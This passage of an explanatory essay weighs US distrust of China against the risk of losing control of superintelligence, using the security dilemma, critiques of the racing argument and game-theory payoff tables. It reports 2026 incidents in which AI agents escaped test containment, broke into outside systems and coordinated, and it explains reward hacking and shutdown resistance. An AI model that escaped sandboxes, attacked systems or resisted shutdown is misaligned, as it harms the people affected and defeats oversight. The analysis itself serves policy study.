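# Rival states and superintelligence: reconciling distrust of an adversary with fear of losing control

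## The two fears and why they pull apart

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. Nobody has built one, but governments and strategic analysts already argue over how states should behave while developing it. One fear is that a hostile state could build it first and use it to dominate everyone else. Another is that the system could escape its builder's control, in which case it would matter little which country had built it. Fear of the rival gives states a reason to hurry, even though the risk of losing control is a reason to slow down. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which lead the field.

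Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, has a job that almost requires him to have both fears. In October 2026 President Trump put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that its purpose is to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that he had already rejected a pause while other countries press on, and he likened the task to promoting aviation and air safety at the same time. The dangers he talks about are mostly cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure, though, so this example uses a partly imaginary official, someone in his job who also believes that a rushed system might permanently escape human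 control.

(A caution about words. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reported. An American official who speaks of leading in superintelligence may simply mean AI.)

### What follows from each fear alone

An official who feared only China would want speed. What she fears is a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how a modest lead might grow into one. AI systems already help engineers to build the next AI systems. If they came to match the most competent humans at most cognitive work, they could take over much more of that research, each generation would speed up the next,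 and a state that was a little ahead could soon be far ahead. Some analysts worry that such a state could locate and destroy its enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. (The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. He expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.)

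On this view, the US should build up compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems), keep the best chips away from China, and remove whatever slows American laboratories. House Speaker Mike Johnson reasons along these lines. He said in September 2026 that rushing AI regulation into law would mean that the US "will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). For someone with only this fear, every month of delay does harm and brings no benefit.

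An official who feared only loss of control would want the delay. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, so a fault that engineers notice and repair does not count. The worry starts with training, where developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right. The reward is a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways of collecting it. Good behaviour in training is also compatible with many goals, and developers cannot easily tell which one they have produced, particularly now that leading systems can often recognise a test. A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

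Rendall and colleagues do not claim that this is certain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But building a system without regard for safety is quicker than building a safe one, so haste adds to the risk, however large or small it is to begin with. That is a reason to slow down, and in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the United States were the only country able to build such a system, a pause would only delay the benefits.

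The official with both fears cannot simply combine the two recommendations. To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that in an all-out race the US has an 80% chance of finishing first, a rushed American system has a 20% chance of escaping control, and a rushed Chinese one has a 25% chance. A country that slows down cuts its own system's risk of escape to 5%. The US's chance of finishing first falls to 40% if it slows alone, but stays at 80% if both countries slow.

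| | Loss of control | China has a superintelligence under its control | The US has one under its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| The US slows alone | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Both slow | 5% | 19% | 76% |

If the official slows alone, she lowers the chance of loss of control by four points but raises the chance of Chinese dominance by thirty. She should do so only if she thinks loss of control is more than seven times as bad as Chinese dominance, with both measured against an American success. With different numbers, such as a longer American lead or a more careless rival, slowing alone might look much better. The mutual slowdown makes a controlled Chinese system slightly more likely than the race does, because fewer systems of any kind escape control. But the chance of loss of control falls by a large amount only when China slows as well, which is why so much of the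 case for racing rests on the claim that China will race regardless.

The table omits war. Rendall and colleagues count it as a separate danger of racing because a race would leave each side unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it was shifting. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### The security dilemma

China's choice also depends on what the US does. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this can set states against each other even when all of them would be content with the status quo.

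Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British meant to use it for. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew very well, that Britain could take Germany's colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

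A similar pattern is visible in AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies should keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible so that they have time to develop AI carefully. China's Foreign Ministry replied, as CBS News reported, that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. The lead Amodei presented as a margin for caution looks to Beijing like a plan to keep China behind. A commentary in Chinese state media, Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, describes the rest of the spiral, in which Washington treats a narrowing gap as a threat and imposes restrictions, China builds up its own capacity in response, and Washington takes the build-up for a new threat. The commentary has an obvious interest in blaming the American side and omits anything China did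 to cause alarm, but the sequence it describes is the same as Jervis's.

The dilemma's severity depends on what a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. Jervis thought this was the strongest force behind the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated has room for error and time to see what the other side does. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." An AI policymaker who believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage is in the advocates' position. Even a faint suspicion of China gives her a reason to race, whereas she could wait for evidence if she thought second place was survivable.

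### Three kinds of distrust

"We cannot trust China" can mean at least three things, and so can the same sentence with "America" in it.

One doubt is whether the rival wants to dominate or only to avoid being dominated. The evidence is what a state says, builds and forgoes over several years. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying to beat the US to superintelligence, at least in public, and they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Such evidence is easy to misread. Jervis recounts that Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate in 1949 that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty was showing a guilty conscience. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be proof of Soviet aggression. The British made the opposite mistake when they took Hitler for a man with limited grievances. Even a correct reading can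 become outdated, because leaders change and cannot bind their successors. An arrangement that makes a wrong guess survivable may therefore be more useful than further evidence. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to strike first.

A separate doubt is whether the rival would keep an agreement it had signed. Even a state with no wish to dominate anybody may cheat because it suspects that the other side is cheating. The natural answers are inspection and breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other defects. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that it is uncertain whether states would accept the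 monitoring a moratorium needs, and that better algorithms may in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Jervis noted that even a perfect inspection system can only relieve immediate worries and give warning. It cannot guarantee that the other state will not turn aggressive later.

Another concern is competence. A rival could want only peace, keep every agreement it signed, and still lose control of its own system. Counting its chips would not reveal the problem, but safety test results, an honest record of incidents, and the quality of its safety research could help to. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, described the Shanghai AI laboratory to CBS News as a "highly reputable body" working on AI safety. That is some evidence, but it can't replace test results. Common tests, incident reporting and sharing safety methods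 could help, and none of these requires either government to trust the other's aims.

Arguments go wrong when people use evidence about one doubt to answer another. In June 2026 President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI. That is some evidence that China's leaders take the danger seriously, but it does not show that Chinese laboratories could contain a dangerous system, or that Beijing would keep to a limit designed to prevent secret violations if it agreed to one. Similarly, American hawks may be right about China's ambitions without having shown that an inspected agreement would fail, since inspections are meant to let states that distrust each other make agreements.

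### A harm that falls on both rivals

Rivals usually don't share military risks. If a Chinese missile blows up on its launch pad, the United States loses nothing and may be relieved. But if a state lost control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), the danger would spread to other states. Rendall and colleagues describe how such a system might copy itself across the internet, break into critical infrastructure for bargaining power, or offer its services to foreign governments. Even without hostility, it could use up resources that people depend on while pursuing an unrelated goal. They conclude that "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI".

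The official has reason to want Chinese laboratories to be both slow and careful, but a policy that serves one aim can harm the other. Chip restrictions may hold China back, but a state that thinks it is falling behind is under more pressure to skip safety work. Sharing safety methods is easier to justify. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. Rendall and colleagues expect that if one state found a way to make superintelligence follow human aims and shared it, other states would probably adopt it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants the US to keep its lead, partly through export controls on chips, and also to talk to China about shared dangers as Washington once talked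 to Moscow, according to NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He has also argued that the US could fall behind China if it waits for a major accident before setting safety rules, as LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI* reported, so the two fears do not always conflict.

A shared harm gives governments a shared motive only if they believe in it, and several senior Americans believe in it only weakly or not at all. Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that he gets "a little worried" when technology companies announce that they have lost control of their tools, according to Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026). The same month, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, according to Arvinte's *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea* (2026), which relayed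 the remark from the New York Post. Belief may not be enough either, because the shared harm changes very little for an official who thinks defeat is worse than extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than live under communism.

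### The incidents of 2026

Until recently the fear of losing control rested mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. NPR reported that more than 1,000 agents took part in the escape and that some of them divided up roles and shared information. Leicht adds in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. Nobody had authorised the agents to attack outside systems. These events fall well short of loss of control as defined above, since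 people could investigate the OpenAI agents afterwards and establish what they had done, and Clark himself calls them "warning shots". But they show that containment can fail at leading laboratories, even with systems far weaker than a superintelligence. They also put the safety competence of American companies in question as much as that of Chinese ones.

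## The argument for racing and the objections to each premise

A person can want the United States to reach superintelligence first and still believe that the system might escape control. Many advocates of racing grant that danger and reply that losing to China would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will give the state that controls it a decisive advantage.
2. China will pursue it whatever the United States does.
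3. Chinese dominance would be bad enough to justify some risk of losing control.
4. The United States is likelier than China to build superintelligence safely.

They conclude that the United States should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a state races when the wish to finish first mainly drives its decisions about advanced AI. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rival's. A state that only wants a strong AI industry is not racing in this sense. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Many writers discuss a race to AGI because they expect it to bring a decisive advantage itself, or to lead quickly to a system that does.)

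Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Superintelligence, he wrote in a passage quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and in the race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. By September 2026 President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues quote him, and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that regulation would lose the race to China depends almost entirely on the premise that China won't slow down.

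Mateusz, who analyzed the argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that for years "AI race" could mean ordinary economic competition, and that the idea of a race for world domination became prominent only in 2024. Politicians still switch between the two meanings. A person can want American companies to sell more AI than Chinese ones without accepting any of the four premises, but the case for risking catastrophe so that the country finishes first depends on all of them or something close to them.

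### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

A decisive advantage over China would require a way around its nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on much of this area, and James Fearon's chapter addresses deterrence most directly. According to the editors' summary, he thinks AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody could test them under real conditions before a country's survival depended on them. The defender also has many possible countermeasures, including decoys, random movements, control systems cut off from outside networks, and other ways of delivering a bomb. So even a state with a huge AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear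 power. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

An advocate of racing can answer that Fearon is judging a superintelligence by the countermeasures people can think of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This reply keeps open the possibility that a superintelligence could disarm a deterrent, but it weakens the rest of the argument for racing, because we have little reason to expect to control a system too clever for us to predict.

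Even if an AI system could defeat today's armed forces, its owner's rivals would have AI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare AI progress to a ladder of capability levels. Dominating a rival may take a very long lead, such as being on rung 30 when the rival is on rung 15, whereas advocates of racing often picture a rung from which a state can dominate everyone below it, including a rival one rung down. Long leads are hard to get if advancing the frontier costs more and more while followers can copy. A follower can train its system on the outputs of the leader's, or steal the leader's model. The general view in 2025 was that AI companies were at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means a company can hold off the most determined state attackers. Some analysts also think military strength will continue to depend on large numbers of weapons such as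 drones, which still have to be manufactured.

The advocate's best answer is an intelligence explosion, in which runaway feedback in AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. Nobody can rule this out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a system gives a state a decisive advantage only if the state controls it, and that control is hardest to keep when each generation of AI replaces the last within weeks or months. The scenario that best supports the first premise therefore makes it harder to believe that America, or anyone else, would build the system safely.

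Mateusz also questions whether a very powerful state can impose its values without sacrificing more than it is willing to. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but, in Mateusz's judgement, failed in all three. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons. The wars are decent evidence against an easy victory, but the island is much weaker evidence because, as Mateusz partly concedes, no industrial state has had much to gain by subduing it. A state that wanted only to disarm its rival, not remake it, might need less power.

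The first premise looks doubtful to me... 

an official might say, but even a one-in-ten chance of Chinese domination is worth a great effort to prevent. That is a fair reply, though consistency obliges her to take a one-in-ten chance of losing control just as seriously. Nor would a race be harmless if the prize turned out not to exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that governments act on what they believe, so fear of a technically impossible first strike could still provoke an attack. And two states that raced for dominance without reaching it might end up, as Mateusz suggests, in a new Cold War with more dangerous weapons.

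### Would China race anyway?

According to Rendall and colleagues, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, and concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from looser rules at home. Some of the people telling the story probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

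The Commission's report is weak evidence of China's intentions. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it cited no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz himself thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants China to lead in AI but treats this as one priority among many, and cares more about particular applications than about general intelligence. The party had not said clearly whether it would pursue a system that could dominate the world.

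Some signs do suggest that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their doubts about a Chinese race concern only its public conduct, and a government with a crash programme would have good reason to keep it secret. Such a programme would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but a government could build them for ordinary commercial AI and change their use later. The threat could also be real even if American companies exaggerate it, so their role in spreading the story bears on its reliability but doesn't settle whether it is true.

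The evidence on whether America itself is racing is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. The US government has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on racing would be unlikely to do. But American rhetoric has hardened since then, and officials now speak openly of leading in superintelligence. Someone in Beijing could argue from public statements alone that America is racing, while an American would find it harder to make that case about China.

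The premise, however, concerns what China would do under different American policies, which the evidence so far doesn't address. China might not be racing now but start later, or it might be racing now because it expects America to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely because it leads Chinese leaders to believe that they must hurry to avoid domination and that an agreement to hold back is out of reach, even if it isn't. The premise could then come true because Americans acted on it. Mateusz gives the atomic bomb as a precedent, since the Manhattan Project and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki drove the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal.

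The advocate can reply that China has its own reasons to want superintelligence, such as wealth and military power, and that Chinese leaders might treat American restraint as a chance to get ahead. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone and hoping that China follows. It does less against an inspected agreement, because "whatever the United States does" has to cover that as well, and nobody has tested how China would respond to a firm offer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave a gap here that an advocate of racing should press. They decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will, on the ground that no such certainty exists. A real official will rarely be certain, but she might be 80% sure, and they offer her no way to tell whether that is enough. (The answer depends on how she ranks the outcomes, which is the business of the game models.)

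### How much risk is Chinese dominance worth?

An official who would rather be "dead than Red" would accept almost any amount of risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned against this attitude. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they wrote that if several powers reason this way, the result is "global Russian roulette". An official who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe for her own country's project is also relying on every rival to stop at one gamble, but a rival with the same attitude will keep gambling.

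A state can reach a similar conclusion without Cold War bravado. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the example of a United States that is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival counts both outcomes as total defeat, so it builds the system because a 10% chance of defeat is better than a 20% chance, even though building it also risks everyone else's lives.

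The result depends on that way of counting. If the whole 20% is a chance of Chinese dominance, and the official thinks loss of control is more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, then on the same figures she should hold back. Someone could easily put the ratio higher than two if they expect Chinese dominance to leave survivors and later generations, and perhaps to end with the fall of the regime, while extinction would leave nobody. The physicist Arthur Compton made an extreme version of this argument when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

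An advocate can defend the premise by saying that rule backed by superintelligence, unlike Nazi rule, might never end. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian state in power indefinitely, and Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable, given how well superintelligence could watch, coerce and manipulate people. Permanent tyranny might be nearly as bad as extinction, and some people would say worse. This is the strongest argument for accepting a risk of losing control, but it supports only a limited risk, and the limit depends on how likely a Chinese victory is to bring permanent tyranny. China's present government is authoritarian, but that doesn't establish that it would try to rule other countries forever, or that it could.

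Advocates of racing seldom say how high a risk they would accept. The omission matters because experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system might be weak, or people might contain it, so the figure isn't a forecast of catastrophe. Still, a reader who took it as a rough guide to the difficulty of control could accept a 2% risk to prevent Chinese dominance but reject a race that carries a 20% risk.

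### Would America build it more safely?

The argument for racing depends on how an American system built in a race would compare with a Chinese one. Comparing the two countries' current laboratories, regulators and safety records is not enough, because a hurried American project might be less safe than American laboratories are today.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US government would put safety first. They note that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the right aims. In early 2025 the administration set out to dismiss all federal employees on probation, who included most of those working on AI. An advocate of racing might answer that private companies do most of the safety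 work and publish far more about their failures than Chinese companies do. Even if that is true, it does not settle whether the United States would develop superintelligence more safely than China, because openness about failures is only one part of preventing them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the harm a race does. In the model, a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle safely. Safety research raises that level, and the developer uses tests and forecasts to see when its systems are about to pass it. It must then be able to stop.

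A developer in a race may find that its next system is dangerous and build it anyway, because stopping would let its rival get ahead. Much safety research consists of testing for such dangers, including deception and hidden aims, and this work is less valuable if developers can't act on the results. Most researchers who work on methods for using untrustworthy AI safely admit that these methods will fail above some level of capability, so the methods also depend on developers being able to stop before reaching it.

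Speed does more direct harm by reducing how much safety work researchers can do before AI reaches each level of capability. If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it as an assistant. Competition also shifts people and computers from safety to capability. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies are already cutting corners in this way, according to the editors' summary in Kreps and colleagues.

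Advocates of racing have a good reply to part of this. Safety research needs capable systems, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose. If progress on safety comes mainly from progress on capability, an extra year with weak systems helps very little. But the reply depends on a racing state setting its best systems to work on safety when it could use them to get further ahead. It also doesn't apply to a pause at a high level of capability, where researchers would have both strong systems and time. Aschenbrenner himself wanted a lead partly so that America could use some of it to work on safety, which is a reason to slow down at the right moment.

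Building a system that faithfully does what its owners want would prevent only one of the five routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a takeover by AI with aims of its own. The owners could still misuse the system, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop it. A series of rapid disruptions could bring down the institutions that a society relies on, or people could hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Laws, treaties and institutions are the main protection against these dangers, and faster computers don't make legislatures work faster. Racing would therefore leave the winner less time to prepare, though an advocate can fairly point out that most of these dangers would also follow from a Chinese victory.

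Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody. If ten projects could each build superintelligence and nine of them hold back, the tenth can still cause the catastrophe. An advocate of racing can reply that somebody careless will try it sooner or later, so a more careful country should build it first. For that to help, the careful country must stay careful while it hurries, and it must then be able to stop the careless one without a war, which again requires a decisive advantage.

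### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman object to the argument as a whole. They accept two assumptions that an advocate of racing needs: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly, even for the winner.

The assumption about military advantage requires more than it appears to. If AI improved armed forces gradually, other states could keep up, or could see the danger and interfere in time. To get decisively ahead, a state would need a very rapid jump in capabilities that also undermined its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman ask what a rational rival would do if it foresaw such a jump.

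It might well attack. Chinese leaders who expected an American system to cancel their deterrent would face permanent subordination, and they would have to act before the system was finished. They needn't launch an all-out nuclear war, which would be suicidal. They could try cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, and hope that the fighting stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which America could avoid this risk:

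- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race.
- America might hide how far it had got. That would be very hard with a project so large, since a rival could watch its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
- China might expect to win, or at least think its chances too good to risk a war. But then the race would be close, and America would have no spare time to spend on safety.

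Racing has a drawback for America whether or not China can steal its research. If China can, as the Soviet Union did from the Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy, it keeps pace and America gains no lasting lead. If China can't, it has more reason to attack.

An advocate of racing can reply that nuclear powers don't bomb each other's computers. Rendall and colleagues concede that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or America going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The reply could also weaken the case for racing, since Chinese leaders who are too sceptical about superintelligence to fight over it may also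 be too sceptical to race for it.

Sarah Kreps offers a more surprising defence of speed, according to the editors' summary of her chapter in Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got and each may misjudge the others. A faster race would shorten that period, provided it was also transparent. But a race gives both sides reasons for secrecy, so it may be fast without being transparent.

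The next part of the trap is the risk of losing control, which Katzke and Futerman argue is higher if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, whatever the risk was to begin with. A system that could overwhelm the world's armed forces could also overwhelm the country that built it. And the sudden jump that a decisive advantage requires is the worst case for safety, because methods that worked on one generation may fail on the next before anybody can replace them. An advocate of racing can best reply that a higher risk can still be small. If control turns out to be easy, a sudden jump might raise the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 1%, and a state might rationally accept that. Katzke and Futerman can't exclude this, since they don't estimate the risk, but an advocate would need evidence that control is easy.

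Finally, even if America avoids a war and keeps control of its superintelligence, the system that gives the country power over every other state would also give the few people directing it power over every other American. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, ask how Congress could oversee the agency in charge, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. The system would also make a coup much easier. Racing makes these problems worse because the government would build the system fast and in secret, with no public say in its design. If the point of racing is to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, winning might undermine the democracy it was meant to protect.

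An advocate of racing could reply that American democracy would at least start with elections, courts and a free press, and may prefer a risk of tyranny at home to the near certainty of authoritarian rule if China wins and dominates the world. That preference is sensible if one of the two must win, but it gives no reason to prefer an American victory to a world in which nobody has such a system yet. The risk of tyranny at home also makes an American victory less valuable than the argument for racing assumes.

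An advocate could also try to avoid these problems by giving up the claim that the advantage would be decisive, and arguing instead that AI may bring a large military benefit that builds up over decades. China would then have less reason to attack, and engineers would have more time to correct mistakes. But coming second would be much less terrible. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the losers couldn't be dominated if they stood together, and they might catch up. A country could still reasonably compete for such an advantage, as countries do with other technologies, but it would be harder to justify risking extinction to get it.

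Katzke and Futerman infer from the trap that both states would rather hold back if each could trust the other to do the same, because a race is dangerous for everyone in it. They don't claim that a state should hold back while its rival races, and in their model that state is better off racing too. Their argument is therefore a case for seeking an agreement, and an official convinced that no agreement is possible could accept all of it and still vote to race.

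(These critics are also less independent than a list of papers suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the three authors of the Rendall paper, and Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, where Mateusz wrote the post on the racing argument. Their agreement should count for less than that of several unconnected groups.)

### Does the risk cancel out?

Such an official might also argue that if a superintelligence is equally likely to escape whether Americans or Chinese build it, the risk of escape is no reason to prefer one builder over the other. That would leave only the question of who should win, and she would prefer America.

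This is correct if the risk is fixed. As an invented example, suppose the chance of losing control is 20% whoever wins, and America's chance of finishing first is 40% if it is careful and 60% if it hurries.

| Risk fixed at 20% | Loss of control | A controlled Chinese system | A controlled American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| America hurries | 20% | 32% | 48% |

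Hurrying raises the chance of an American victory by sixteen percentage points, lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by the same amount, and changes nothing else. So anyone who prefers an American victory should hurry, even if they think losing control would be infinitely bad.

Now suppose the chance of losing control is 10% if America is careful, but 20% if America hurries and China speeds up in response.

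| Hurrying raises the risk | Loss of control | A controlled Chinese system | A controlled American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| America hurries | 20% | 32% | 48% |

Hurrying still raises America's chance of a controlled system by twelve points, but it also raises the chance of losing control by ten. It is now a mistake if the drop in value from Chinese dominance to loss of control is more than 1.2 times the drop from American victory to Chinese dominance. How bad it would be to lose control is therefore now one of the main things the official needs to know.

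So the cancelling argument works only if racing doesn't change the risk, and the evidence about safety work suggests that it does. A hurried project has less time for research and more reason to ignore its own warnings. It may also frighten the rival into hurrying. Equal risk for the two countries isn't enough to make the argument work. In the second table, the two countries' systems are equally dangerous within each row, but the rows differ in how fast both countries are going.

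Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a weaker version of the argument, which holds up better, as an objection to their own view. If China is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever America does, so by joining in America adds only a little to the risk and greatly reduces the chance of Chinese dominance. Similarly, in the previous section's made-up figures, America slowing down alone cut the chance of losing control by just four points. If a rival will race regardless, the cancelling argument is nearly right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that America's choices affect whether China races, because an American race creates fear and because America can make offers and threats. If they are right, an official who treats the danger as fixed overlooks the part of it that she can change.

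## When pausing is rational: the game models

An official who doesn't know what China will do has four outcomes to rank: both countries pause, both race, only China races, or only the official's own country races. Game theorists classify such problems by how the players rank the outcomes, and the argument about superintelligence is mostly over two of the possible rankings.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
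|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | She races alone | Both pause | Both race | She pauses alone |
| Trust game | Both pause | She races alone | Both race | She pauses alone |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whether China pauses or races. China is in the same position, so both race, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Promises don't help, because a country that believed its rival's promise would still race. In the trust game, racing is still the best reply to racing, but pausing is the best reply to pausing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing only its own choice, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman's "Manhattan Trap" argues, in effect, that the race to superintelligence is a trust game.

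### A worked example

An example with invented numbers, simpler than any of the published models, shows what determines which of the two games the states are playing. Suppose two states are equally capable. Each values winning at 1, losing at 0, and a loss of control at −C, whichever state built the system. If C is 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. If both states pause, each has an even chance of finishing first later, and there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, it always finishes first, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

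The official's average payoffs are then:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| She races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

(The 0.375 is half of the 75% of cases in which two racers avoid catastrophe.)

If China pauses, pausing too gives her 0.5 and racing gives her 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when 0.15C is more than 0.35, or C is above about 2.3. If China races, pausing gives her −0.15C and racing too gives her 0.375 − 0.25C, so pausing is better when 0.10C is more than 0.375, or C is above 3.75.

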